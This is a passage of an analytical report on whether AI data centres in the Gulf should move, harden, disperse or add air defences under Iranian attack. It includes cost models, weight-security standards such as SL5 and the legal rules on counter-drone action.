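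Moving pays when the expected loss from staying is greater than the cost of moving:

5 × *p* × $3 billion > $500 million

The break-even yearly probability, *p*, is 3.3%, or 3.6% if the calculation reflects that a site can be destroyed only once. If the safer country has some risk too, *p* is the difference between the two countries' probabilities.

This first estimate overstates some losses and omits others. The table corrects it one step at a time, and each row includes the corrections from the rows above it.

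| What the owner counts | Break-even yearly chance | Chance of what |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion lost whenever the attack comes | 3.3% | Total loss |
| Chips and servers lose a fifth of their original price each year | 4.8% | Total loss |
| Only one damaging attack in four destroys the site | 19% | Any damaging attack |
| Lost income of $100 million a month | 6.9% | Any damaging attack |
| Later losses discounted at 6% a year | 7.9% | Any damaging attack |

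Falling chip prices raise the break-even because an attack in the fifth year destroys equipment that is already nearly worthless. For simplicity, the calculation holds the shell's value at $1.2 billion.

Partial damage makes a much larger difference. The table assumes that three in four attacks are like the light strike in the UAE. A strike like that would ruin about $41 million of new equipment at the example facility. An owner that counted only property damage would stay in the Gulf even if it expected a damaging attack every six years.

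Lost income reverses most of that correction. A light strike closes the site for six months and a total loss for two years, so the average closure is ten and a half months. The table uses $100 million a month, half of what the facility could earn at full capacity with new chips, because rental prices fall as chips age. It also leaves out the value that destroyed chips would have lost during the two-year closure anyway, since the lost income already covers it. At $200 million a month, the final break-even falls from 7.9% to 4.6%.

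If the yearly chance of a damaging attack is 7.9% and one such attack in four destroys the site, the yearly chance of total destruction is about 2%. With the corrections, moving therefore becomes attractive at a lower risk of total loss than the simple estimate of 3.3%. The one-in-four share is only a guess. Iranian drones ruined part of a building in March, and Iranian media claimed that the country's missiles destroyed a building in July.

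The result also depends on how long the war lasts. Suppose the chance of an attack is 10% in a year of war and 0.5% in a year of peace, as in the earlier insurance example. Staying through three years of war followed by two of peace would then cost the owner an expected $426 million, slightly less than moving. With four years of war, the expected cost of staying would rise to $532 million, and moving would be cheaper. At the full $200 million a month, two years of war would be enough to justify moving.

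An owner whose building is finished would also have to write off the $1.2 billion shell if it left, unless someone would buy it. That raises the cost of leaving to $1.7 billion and the break-even chance of being hit to about 27% a year. Few owners would expect to be hit that often, which helps to explain why Amazon is replacing infrastructure in the UAE even though it told its customers to leave.

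The company deciding whether to move may also have little of its own money at risk. Soliman points out that Gulf states put up the capital for many of these projects. If a state-backed company owned the building and the chips, an American tenant would lose computing time in an attack but no property. It would have less reason to leave, provided it could find other machines afterwards.

### Will American firms leave?

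The argument that the companies will leave has four premises: the danger will last, other countries can take the capacity, the companies' contracts allow them to leave, and governments will not stop them.

The danger has already outlasted one ceasefire, and Iran and the United States exchanged new strikes around the beginning of September. Soliman is more optimistic, because Gulf air defences had stopped about 93% of Iran's ballistic missiles and 95% of its drones by 6 May. But Iran had fired more than 7,400 missiles and drones, so about 400 still got through, and the figures predate the July attack on Bahrain. It is reasonable to assume that the danger will last for the next few years, but a data centre that opens in 2028 might run until 2040, and nobody can say whether Iran will still be attacking its neighbours then.

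Other countries could take some of the capacity, but not quickly. *Capacity* describes India as the natural alternative because it already has undersea cables to the Gulf and a draft policy that offers up to 20 years of tax exemptions. But India had only 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in mid-2025, less than a third of what is planned for the Abu Dhabi campus alone. Its grid is also unreliable in many places, and Mumbai, Chennai and Bengaluru have acute water shortages.

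Malaysia is cheaper than Singapore, and Microsoft, Google and ByteDance have all committed to large projects there. Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because it was short of land and power. Poland offers European Union law and tolerable network delays for some Gulf customers, though it borders both Russian territory and Ukraine. Capacity even suggests Saudi Arabia, because its government has enough money and ambition to protect data centres better than a private company would. A company that doesn't need to be near Gulf customers can also build in the United States, as most already do.

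Contracts seem to do little to stop companies from abandoning planned sites. OpenAI has no lease to break, and most of the pipeline still exists only as plans. Financial ties may give companies a stronger reason to stay. State-backed Gulf investors own large stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, and in July the Abu Dhabi fund MGX raised $49 billion for AI deals. An AI company that needs Gulf money for its data centres in America may not want to embarrass the investor by abandoning the one in Abu Dhabi.

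Governments are more likely to discourage a departure than to forbid it. A host state can require regulated data to stay in the country, and the United States can refuse to let chips move to a third country. Neither can easily make a company build what it has not promised to build. But under its deal for American chips, the UAE also committed to invest in American data centres, according to Reuters. A large withdrawal would undermine that deal, and Washington might press companies to keep their side of it.

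Soliman argues that threats tend to make states invest more in a strategic industry, citing South Korea, Taiwan and Ukraine. These examples support his prediction that Gulf governments will keep building, but they are weaker evidence about what Amazon or OpenAI will do. Taiwan's chipmakers are Taiwanese and have far more of their business on the island than any American cloud company has in the Gulf. Winston Ma, a professor at New York University, expects hyperscalers to spread their investments. He told Fattah and colleagues that, without long-term commitments from hyperscalers, Gulf projects risked becoming "high-tech real estate with empty servers".

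The four premises therefore support a partial departure. Foreign companies can easily put large new training clusters elsewhere, but they have good reasons to keep some capacity in the Gulf for local banks and governments. They do not have to make either choice final yet.

### The value of waiting

A company that builds a data centre cannot get most of the money back if it changes its mind, but if it waits, it can still build later. The benefit of keeping that choice open, which economists call the option value of waiting, can make delay worthwhile even when building now would be profitable on average.

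Suppose a landlord wants to build for customers who have to stay in the UAE. There is an even chance that the war will end within a year, and the landlord will know by then. If it ends, the site will be worth $1 billion more than it costs. If it continues, the site will be worth $700 million less than it costs.

build now = 0.5 × $1 billion − 0.5 × $700 million = $150 million

wait a year = 0.5 × $1 billion / 1.06 = $472 million

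Building now has a positive expected value, but waiting is worth $322 million more because the landlord can avoid building a site that would lose money. Greater uncertainty increases the advantage of waiting. If the outcomes were a gain of $1.3 billion or a loss of $1 billion, building now would still be worth $150 million, but waiting would be worth $613 million.

This example leaves out some risks of waiting. Customers may sign with a competitor, and someone else may get the grid connection. The landlord also gains nothing by waiting if another year brings no useful news. The June ceasefire, for example, might have misled anyone who took it for the end of the war.

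A company that can build anywhere has less reason to wait. In the Carnegie model, the UAE's peacetime advantage over the United States is worth about $350 million, while a year's delay costs $543 million. A company that stopped building for a year to see whether the Gulf became safe would therefore lose more than it could save by building there. It would do better to build elsewhere now and keep the right to add a Gulf site later, if that right is cheap. OpenAI's 10-gigawatt lease and its unsigned Abu Dhabi lease fit that strategy, though the company may not have planned it that way.

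The UAE can keep its options open by building in stages. It has spent the money for the first 200 MW, but it can still change the location, design or size of most of the other 4.8 GW. However, if the UAE waits for American companies to commit as tenants while they wait for it to show them a protected site, the later phases may remain unbuilt even after the fighting stops.

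## Hardening: dispersal, concrete, burial and protection against theft

An owner who stays in a dangerous country can harden a data centre with measures that keep attackers out, limit damage or get the machines running again sooner. Fast repair matters because lost income is nearly all the cost of a light strike.

### What $60 million buys

Security spending can reach 5% of a data centre's construction cost, John Bekisz of the consultancy Guidepost Solutions told Forbes. For the example facility, whose shell costs $1.2 billion, that would be $60 million. Fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers would take $5–20 million of that, based on an estimate from Collin Sloan of the security company IronSite. Most of the rest would go on cameras, sensors, access control and stronger walls. Both men work for firms that sell security, so they have an interest in persuading owners to spend more.

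This money helps against burglars, saboteurs on foot and truck bombs, which do less damage if a barrier stops them far from the building. It does not pay for drone defence, a cavern or a second site, and a blast-resistant roof would use up most of it.

At the 0.13 rate used earlier, the $60 million costs $7.8 million a year over the life of the building. If the yearly chance of a light strike is 1%, the expected loss is $12.4 million a year, and the spending pays for itself only if it cuts that loss by at least 63%. If the chance is 10%, a 6% cut is enough. Heavy protection against drones is therefore easy to justify in Bahrain but hard to justify in Finland, though the case may differ for other threats.

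The table gives rough costs for the example facility. The figures for concrete, diesel and the cavern are estimates explained below.

| Measure | What it stops | What it does not stop | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers | Intruders and truck bombs | Drones, missiles and staff with passes | $5–20 million |
| Concrete roof and walls, one metre thick | Fragments and probably a small drone | Heavy missiles, or damage to outdoor equipment | About $54 million, plus a stronger frame |
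| Shelters for transformers | Fragments and some drones | A direct hit by a large missile | No reliable public price |
| Diesel for the backup generators | Loss of the grid for days | Damage to the site's own wiring or cooling | About $600,000 a day |
| Rock cavern | Drones and most missiles | Loss of the cooling, power or cables outside | About $225 million, plus delay |
| Five sites instead of one | Total loss to a few weapons | A large campaign | $20–80 million for extra perimeters, plus slower training |

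### Concrete, transformers and cooling

Suppose the building is 300 metres long, 150 metres wide and 10 metres high. A metre of concrete on the roof and outer walls takes about 54,000 cubic metres. At an assumed $1,000 per cubic metre for heavily reinforced concrete in place, that costs $54 million, or 4.5% of the shell cost. The roof would weigh about 110,000 tonnes, so the columns and foundations would also have to be much stronger. An owner can design a new building to carry that weight, but could hardly add such a roof to a finished one full of running machines.

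A metre of good concrete has a fair chance of stopping a Shahed drone, whose warhead usually weighs about 50 kilograms. Cruise missiles like those Iran fired at Bahrain in July can carry warheads of several hundred kilograms and are much more likely to break through.

Walls inside the building may be better value. In March, firefighters cut the power to whole Amazon buildings, and their water ruined equipment that the drones had missed. If each hall has its own power supply, drains and fire barriers, a fire crew can shut down one hall and leave the others running. Limiting the closure to a quarter of the example facility would save up to $150 million of income a month.

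Transformers are small enough to shelter. Ukraine has protected many of its grid's transformers with stone-filled baskets, which stop fragments, and with concrete shelters that can withstand some drones. An owner can also keep a spare transformer some distance away. If the spare shortened a closure from six months to three, it would save up to $600 million. Few other purchases save as much for their price, but a spare doesn't help if a strike also wrecks the switchgear and the owner has no replacement for it.

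Cooling is harder to protect because almost all the electricity that enters the building leaves it as heat. The cooling units have to release tens of megawatts into outside air or water, so an owner can't seal them in concrete. The owner can instead put them in separate groups, shield them from the side and install more than the site needs. If ten groups are enough and the site has twelve, it can lose two and still run at full power.

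Generators protect against the loss of the grid, but supplying a 100 MW load takes roughly 600,000 litres of diesel a day, about 20 tanker loads. At a dollar a litre, the fuel costs less than a tenth of what the facility can earn in a day. The owner could afford to run on diesel for weeks if tankers could keep delivering it through a war zone.

### Going underground

Most underground data centres occupy old caves, mines or military shelters, according to *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026). The Swedish internet provider Bahnhof runs one called Pionen in a 1943 civil defence bunker about 30 metres below Stockholm, and is converting another wartime bunker in Gothenburg. The storage company Iron Mountain has a data centre in a former limestone mine at Boyers, Pennsylvania, which has a single entrance road and a steady temperature of about 12°C.

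A new cavern costs far more than a reused one. The American military's Cheyenne Mountain complex in Colorado, in operation since 1967, cost about $142 million, or around $1.4 billion in today's money. It covers only about two hectares, but its designers meant it to survive a nuclear attack, and few data-centre owners need that much protection.

Singapore's oil storage caverns at Jurong are a better guide to the price of bare cavern space. The first phase opened in 2014 and cost S$950 million for 1.47 million cubic metres, or roughly US$500 per cubic metre. At that price, a cavern big enough for the example building would cost $225 million, nearly a fifth of the shell cost. Construction prices have risen since, but the rock would replace some of the building's walls and roof.

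Jurong's first phase took about seven years to build. In the Carnegie study's model, a one-year excavation delay to the example facility would cost $543 million, more than twice as much as the cavern. Using an existing mine avoids much of that wait, but mines are rarely where the owner wants a data centre.

Burial also leaves the cooling exposed, because the heat still has to reach the surface. The data centre in the Lefdal mine, on the Norwegian coast, uses cold water from a fjord, which few other places have. Expanding an underground site is often not feasible unless its designers planned for it, according to TechTarget's *Benefits and challenges of underground data centers*. Having few entrances makes the site easier to guard but harder to leave in an emergency. An attacker who cannot reach the chips can still hit the intake pipes, the substation or the tunnel mouth, and the site will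 stay shut until someone repairs them. Burial therefore protects the $1.8 billion of equipment much better than it protects the income that equipment earns.

### The new plan for the Abu Dhabi campus

The UAE is considering nearly all of these measures for its 5-gigawatt campus. The original plan put the whole campus on 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. In September, six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the government was revising the plan, and four of them said the campus would probably become a network of data centres around the country. Officials had started the review soon after Iran's first attacks.

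Some of the new sites may be underground, and officials are considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Other likely changes include blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, and air defences. Warner (2026), in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*, reports that Dubai may put parts of its new airport underground for the same reason, so the change in how the country builds extends beyond data centres.

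Geography limits the mountain option. Most of the UAE is flat desert, and the mountains are in the north and north-east, in the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Ras Al Khaimah is closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is. Rock would protect the machines there, but missiles aimed at the equipment outside would have a shorter distance to fly, so defenders would have less time to react.

The first gigawatt stays where it is, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Iran has threatened the site and has attacked nearby Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Moving the later phases would take them away from a military target, which adding concrete at the original site could not do.

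G42 told Reuters that work was "progressing as planned" and that the details were under continuous review to meet the security and resilience standards expected of critical infrastructure. This statement and the report of a redesign could both be true, since a company can build the first phase on schedule while the government redesigns the rest.

Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost, how long they would take or how close officials were to a final plan. As a rough guide, at the example facility's shell cost of $12 million per megawatt, land, power and construction for the 4.8 GW beyond the first two buildings would cost $57.6 billion. Security at 5% of that would cost $2.9 billion. Putting everything in caverns at the Jurong price would cost about $11 billion, which helps explain why officials are considering it only for part of the project.

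In early December, the two finished buildings were about to begin commissioning, the testing before normal operation. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that G42's data-centre company, Khazna, was also preparing for the next phase. Khazna is about to deliver a separate 100 MW AI data centre in Ajman, another emirate, according to Nagraj. It is therefore already practical for the UAE to spread AI computing around the country at that scale, whatever the government decides about the campus.

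### Splitting one site into several

*When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) calls on governments to make geographic dispersion a priority. How much dispersion helps depends on how the attacker chooses targets and how many weapons get through.

Suppose the owner of the example facility builds five sites worth $600 million each instead of one worth $3 billion. If every site has the same 2% yearly chance of destruction, the expected loss of property does not change:

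one site: 0.02 × $3 billion = $60 million

five sites: 5 × 0.02 × $600 million = $60 million

The owner is now more likely to lose at least one site, with a 9.6% chance if the risks are independent, but is extremely unlikely to lose them all. The lower risk of total loss matters most to a company with large debts.

Dispersal also lowers the expected loss if the attacker has only a few weapons to spend on data centres. If *k* weapons get through, each destroys one site and the owner has *n* equal sites, then:

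loss = *V* × min(*k* / *n*, 1)

If an attacker uses two such weapons, the owner loses all $3 billion at a single site but only $1.2 billion if the investment is split equally among five. If such an attack happens once in twenty years, dispersal cuts the expected yearly loss from $150 million to $60 million. If the attacker uses five or more weapons, the owner loses everything either way.

| | One site | Five sites |
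|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss, 2% chance for every site | $60 million | $60 million |
| Yearly chance of losing everything, independent risks | 2% | About 3 in a billion |
| Yearly chance of losing everything, risks linked by war | 2% | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Expected yearly loss, two weapons get through once in twenty years | $150 million | $60 million |

The third row assumes that a war comes once in twenty years and that each site then has a 40% chance of being destroyed. This is much more realistic than the second row, because one war would threaten all five sites at once, as happened with Amazon's availability zones.

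It is reasonable to assume an attack with only a few weapons, based on the Gulf so far, where only a handful of the roughly 400 Iranian missiles and drones that had got through by early May had hit data centres. Iran could aim more of them at computing, however. The original Abu Dhabi campus is also less concentrated than the example suggests, since no single drone could destroy 26 square kilometres of buildings. Moving the buildings apart helps mainly by making them less dependent on the same substations, water and roads.

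Each new site needs its own fence, gatehouse, guards and grid connection. Five square sites have about 2.2 (√5) times the perimeter of one square site with the same total area. At Sloan's figure of $5–20 million per site, barriers for the four extra sites would cost $20–80 million. Five sites also need more spare parts than one, and five air-defence systems if the owner wants to protect them all.

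The larger cost may be slower training, because the chips would have to exchange results over longer distances. The time for one message is roughly:

time = message size / bandwidth + distance / signal speed

A 100-megabyte message takes one millisecond to enter a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second. Crossing 10 kilometres of fibre adds only 0.05 milliseconds, but crossing 1,000 kilometres adds five, and a link with more capacity doesn't reduce that delay. In *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues at Corning, which makes optical fibre, simulated a training run split between two data centres with 8,192 chips in all. They found almost no slowdown when the sites were less than 10 kilometres apart. At 1,000 kilometres, training on Nvidia's H100 chips took about 26 times as long, or 17 times with a new hollow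 fibre that carries signals faster.

In that simulation, the sites exchange updates for each layer of the model and wait for the result. Developers can avoid much of the waiting with a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for several steps before the sites combine their changes. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) calculates that splitting a run this way usually adds only a trivial amount of computing. The extra computing becomes significant when there are many sites with limited memory and slow links. The calculation relies on a simulator because nobody has published the precise overhead for the largest models.

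According to *PowerScale* (2026), Microsoft already links data centres in different American states to train single models, and Google spreads its largest training runs over several campuses. They do this mainly because no single site has enough power. *PowerScale* still describes the communication overhead as substantial, which is some evidence against the more optimistic calculation.

For the example facility, a 10% slowdown would waste about $59 million of capital cost a year. Extra perimeters at the top of Sloan's range would add about $10 million. In the two-weapon case, dispersal saves $90 million a year, so it is worthwhile if training slows by less than about 13%. Dispersal is much cheaper for inference. The UAE's sites would be at most a few hundred kilometres apart, so the delay would be manageable for both training and inference, but all the sites would be within range of the same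 missiles.

### Can hardening stop a determined state?

Iran attacked data centres during a war it was already fighting. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a major power would sabotage a rival's AI project for a different reason, to prevent the rival from gaining a decisive lead. The methods range from secretly degrading a training run to bombing the data centre. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

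The paper argues that hardening cannot reliably prevent this sabotage and that the cost of trying would rise sharply. This is plausible if the attacker has many methods. A thick roof doesn't protect the power lines, and burying the lines doesn't stop hackers from attacking the cooling controls or anyone from bribing the staff. The defender has to pay for protection against every method because the attacker needs only one that works. A bunker also takes years to build, and a rival that expects it to be impregnable has a reason to strike before it is finished.

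Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubts that the threat of sabotage is reliable enough to work like nuclear deterrence. An attack must stop the project to be a deterrent, and destroying one building may only delay it. A developer can keep copies of its model elsewhere and resume work if it can find enough machines. On this reasoning, dispersal and spare capacity protect an AI project better than concrete does.

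Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the theory against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that capable states are likely to threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn those threats into stable deterrence. The original paper proposes, among other things, putting AI data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. This would be easier with one remote campus than with a network of sites across a small country.

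The two sides disagree mostly about whether a superpower could stop another superpower's AI programme. An owner in the Gulf, such as Amazon, has the more modest aim of reducing its losses, so a roof that stops most drones is useful even if an American or Chinese bomb could penetrate it.

### Protection against theft by states

Someone stealing a model's weights wants the data centre to keep running, and the owner may never notice the theft. The stolen weights give a rival the result of an expensive training run. In 2024, the research organisation RAND set out five security levels for model weights, each defined by the kind of attacker it should be able to stop.

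| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The most detailed public account of the top level is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and security specialists. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion.

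The building's design is based on American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling of the protected area form a continuous barrier, with no windows except where safety rules require them. Shielding blocks radio signals that could reveal what the machines are doing, and filters stop such signals from escaping along the power lines. Staff may not use wireless devices, and they enter through pairs of interlocking doors that admit one person at a time. Guards must respond to some alarms within five minutes.

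Staff go through five grades of vetting. Only people with the highest grade may enter the protected area without an escort, and at least two of them must be there at any time. Two people must also approve any critical operation on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that private vetting is good enough against a foreign intelligence service, so companies may need their government's help.

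The weights stay in an enclave with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. At one megabit a second, a thief would need about six months to copy a two-terabyte model. That limit would be too tight for a popular chatbot, since it allows enough text for only about 200 users at 100 words a second each. The limit suits a company that uses its best model internally for research, which is the main case the draft addresses.

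There seems to be no public price for a 100 MW site built to this standard. Extra staff would probably be a small part of the cost. By KPMG's American figures, staff for a 100 MW site cost about $13 million a year, so even doubling the workforce would cost little compared with the chips. Delay could cost far more. If shielding and vetting delayed the example facility by six months, the owner would lose $353 million in the Carnegie model, almost six times the $60 million security budget.

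The Task Force hopes to avoid that delay by having companies prepare early. In May 2025, Thiergart (2025) wrote in *Security* that the project aimed to make SL5 possible within three years. The draft now gives 2028 or 2029, and its goal is for companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. They can do so only if they have already built suitable rooms and ordered suitable chips. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* also finds that security is cheaper to include in a new building than to add later.

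Official rules are less advanced. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) drafted guidance for NIST, the American standards agency. It covers the computing systems but leaves the building, power, cooling and staff to a separate project. At a NIST workshop in July, RAND presented a standard for SL3 alongside the Task Force's work on SL5, according to the agenda (NIST, 2026). SL3 is a more realistic target for most owners. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards rarely require enough protection against leaking signals, except at classified sites.

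IAPS expects companies to spend too little on security because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on their competitors and their country. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what to do first. The paper's ten top priorities include joint public and private investment in protection that no company could achieve alone. Some of its authors work for a company that sells AI security, as they disclose, but the same argument supports public spending on other kinds of defence.

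A site built to survive bombing may still be open to spying. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, describe how American and Chinese companies can rent racks in the same hall, sometimes centimetres apart. Any local contractor who comes in to replace servers could plant a listening device or swap a part for one that an intelligence service has altered. Concrete does not stop a technician with a valid pass. Burial helps a little, by blocking radio signals and leaving fewer doors to watch, but data can still be stolen over the network cable.

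Protection against theft can conflict with protection against bombs. The SL5 draft requires each enclave to be in a single facility, and any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the speed limit to be carried on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training one model across several sites infeasible. An owner who had split the example facility into five to survive drone attacks might have to send couriers between the sites every day with the latest changes to the model.

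## Air defence: cost, legal authority and the risk of becoming a target

Air defence is meant to stop a drone before it arrives, whereas walls and spare parts limit the harm it does afterwards. An owner can buy a basic anti-drone system for less than the price of one rack of AI servers. But many governments do not let companies fire such weapons on their own authority, and no company owns interceptors that can stop ballistic missiles.

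### Sensors, jammers, guns and missiles

A defender first has to see the weapon coming. Low-flying drones and cruise missiles stay hidden behind the curve of the earth, so a radar's height matters as much as its power. The distance at which it can see a target over the horizon is roughly:

distance in kilometres = 4.1 × (√radar height + √target height), with heights in metres

A radar on a 20-metre mast could see a drone flying at 100 metres from about 60 kilometres away. A Shahed flies at about 180 kilometres an hour, so the crew would have 20 minutes to respond. A cruise missile flying at 50 metres and 800 kilometres an hour would appear at 47 kilometres and arrive in three and a half minutes.

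Those are upper limits, because many radars cannot detect targets that far away. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* describes Ukraine's mix of radars. A Swedish radar aircraft flying at 6,000 metres detects targets 300–400 kilometres away, large ground radars detect them up to 100 kilometres away, and smaller ones 10–35. A data centre with only a small radar might get 45 seconds' warning of a cruise missile, so it depends on the state for earlier warning.

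Other sensors can fill gaps, but each has limits. Some detect the identification signal that legally operated drones broadcast, which an attacker will switch off. Cameras need clear weather, and microphones work badly near the noisy machinery that every data centre has. Ernst's *Drone Threat to Data Centers* therefore recommends combining several types of sensor at the sites most at risk.

Jamming blocks the radio link between a drone and its pilot, or the satellite signal the drone uses to navigate. It works well against commercial quadcopters. But it may only reduce the accuracy of long-range drones built to resist it, according to *Drones and turrets for businesses*, an August 2026 report by the Ukrainian outlet Business Censor. One Ukrainian company installed powerful jammers without consulting the army. They had no effect on the Russian drones but cut the control links of the army's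 nearby interceptor drones, and the site burned down.

The next layer of defence shoots drones down. Automated turrets with heavy machine guns can hit targets up to a kilometre away. Yevhenii Shevchenko of SHERIFF, a Ukrainian security company that installs them, puts the chance of downing a single propeller-driven Shahed at up to 75%. SHERIFF turns away about half of prospective clients because of their location, since a stray bullet can kill someone four kilometres away. Interceptor drones reach farther and cost about $2,000 each. Wild Hornets, which makes them, says interceptor drones now account for 70% of the Shaheds and decoys that Ukraine destroys.

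Stopping cruise missiles usually requires a missile battery such as NASAMS, a Norwegian-American system. One NASAMS battery near Kyiv has shot down more than 300 missiles and drones, according to Mukhina (2026), in *One Western air-defense battery has shot down more than 300 Russian missiles*. Only a few systems, such as the American Patriot and the Franco-Italian SAMP/T, can stop ballistic missiles.

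| Layer | Works against | Weak against | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and jammers for one site | Small commercial drones | Shaheds and all missiles | $200,000 to a few million |
| One equipped firing position | A single Shahed | Groups of drones, missiles | $110,000–230,000 |
| Control station and 20 interceptor drones | Shaheds | Missiles | $50,000–60,000 |
| NASAMS battery | Drones and cruise missiles | Ballistic missiles | About $200 million |
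| Patriot battery | Cruise and ballistic missiles | Large numbers of cheap drones | About $1.1 billion, including missiles |

The first row uses prices that two people in the industry gave Forbes. The next two rows use Business Censor's figures, converted at about 44 hryvnias to the dollar. The NASAMS price comes from a 2022 American contract for six batteries, and the Patriot price comes from a widely quoted estimate from the same year, so both are probably too low now.

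The owner of the example facility might spend $5 million on sensors, jammers, a turret and interceptors. At the 0.24 rate for equipment that ages fast, that costs $1.2 million a year. A crew needs at least three people, so round-the-clock cover takes about 15, and with their pay and spare parts the total might reach $4 million a year. If the yearly chance of a light strike is 10%, the system pays for itself by cutting the expected loss by 3%. If the chance is 1%, it has to cut the loss by 32%, which is half the reduction the $60 million security budget would need.

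A last layer of defence is particularly useful where the state already stops most attacks. At the Gulf's interception rate of about 95%, each drone has a 5% chance of getting through. If five head for one building, the chance that at least one reaches it is 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). A turret that stops 75% of the remaining drones cuts that to 6%. The turret would do worse if the drones arrived together, because Shevchenko's 75% figure applies to one target at a time.

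A Patriot battery costs $1.1 billion, though no company can realistically buy one. At the 0.13 rate for long-lived assets, that is $143 million a year, excluding soldiers' pay. Full war insurance for the example facility would have cost slightly more in April, at $150 million. For a 5-gigawatt campus worth $150 billion, the same battery would cost less than 1% of the value it protected. Missile defence therefore costs less relative to the value protected when data centres are concentrated. A country that scatters them to survive attack may need a battery for each cluster.

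### Is a $5 million missile worth firing at a $100,000 drone?

Military planners often judge air defence by the cost-exchange ratio:

ratio = defender's cost per interception / attacker's cost per weapon

The cost per interception is the price of a shot divided by its chance of hitting. UNITED24 Media prices a PAC-3, one of the Patriot's missiles, at $5 million and a Shahed at $100,000. Even if every missile hits, the defender spends 50 times as much as the attacker. If a $2,000 interceptor drone hits half the time, each interception costs $4,000, or 4% of the Shahed's price.

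For the owner of one $3 billion site, the ratio is a poor test, since what the drone cost Iran has no bearing on what it would destroy. The owner should compare the price of the shot with the damage it prevents:

benefit of a shot = chance that it stops the drone × chance that the drone would have done the damage × cost of the damage

If a PAC-3 has an 80% chance of stopping a Shahed, and the Shahed has only a 10% chance of causing a light strike costing $1.24 billion, firing the PAC-3 saves an expected $99 million. That is about 20 times the interceptor's price, even though the interceptor costs more than 60 times as much as the drone.

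The ratio is a much better test for a country that must last through a long war. Firing one PAC-3 at each of the 7,400 missiles and drones that Iran had launched by early May would have cost $37 billion and used up about 12 years of production at the 2025 rate of roughly 600 a year. A missile fired at a drone is also unavailable when a ballistic missile arrives an hour later. During a shortage, firing it means giving up whatever it could have protected elsewhere, possibly a hospital.

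The two tests conflict only when the site's owner does not pay that real cost. An owner who gets state missiles for free will want one fired at every drone, while the general in charge will want to save them. Cheap interceptors ease the conflict because a site that can stop Shaheds by itself leaves the expensive missiles for threats that nothing else can stop.

### Who may shoot or jam

In the United States, private data centre operators may watch for drones but not stop them. Ernst explains that only designated government bodies can shoot drones down, jam them or take over their controls, and the Federal Communications Commission bans anyone else from operating jammers. Detection still lets staff warn the police and gives the owner records to show insurers.

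The law has loosened recently, but not for companies. Until December 2025, only federal agencies had explicit authority to shoot down or disrupt drones, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Applaud Congressional Action on Drone Threats*. The SAFER SKIES Act, part of that month's defence legislation, extended this authority to state and local agencies, which must report serious interventions to the federal government within 48 hours (Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*). Federal officials also have until this month, a year after the legislation passed, to tell Congress how to extend the authority to infrastructure owners if those agencies cannot protect them, according to AAAE's *Drone Mitigation Authorities Included for State and Local Law Enforcement in Defense*.

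Two proposals from 2026 would go further. One would let infrastructure operators apply for restrictions on drone flights over their sites, which would make an intruder easier to recognise but would not let anyone shoot it down. The other, a bill from Senator Tom Cotton, would let trained and certified staff at designated high-risk sites disrupt threatening drones. According to Congress.wiki's *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026), the bill would also offer grants for equipment and protect companies from lawsuits unless they were grossly negligent. The authority would expire in 2031. The page records no progress since Cotton introduced the bill in April.

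Gulf rules seem looser. Matt McCrann, formerly of the drone-defence company DroneShield, told Forbes that regulations in the Middle East are more supportive of private companies jamming or intercepting drones. But this is one remark from someone who worked in the industry. No Gulf government appears to have published rules on what a data-centre operator may do, so an owner in Abu Dhabi would need written permission before buying a turret.

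Ukraine has the most developed scheme. Since November 2025, companies have been able to form air-defence crews under military command. A company applies to the defence ministry, agrees with the regional air command on which sites and areas its crew will cover, and pays for drones, radars and vehicles. The armed forces supply weapons and ammunition and give the order to fire. Companies that buy equipment before the air command has approved it sometimes cannot use it at their site.

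Thirty companies had joined the scheme by June, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Thirty companies have already joined the private air defense initiative*, and nearly 100 by mid-October, according to Mukhina's *To scale up air defense without straining the front, Ukraine enlists business* (2026). Joining does not guarantee protection, however. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s private air defense has quadrupled since spring* reports that in the summer, when 51 companies had joined, only four had crews on duty.

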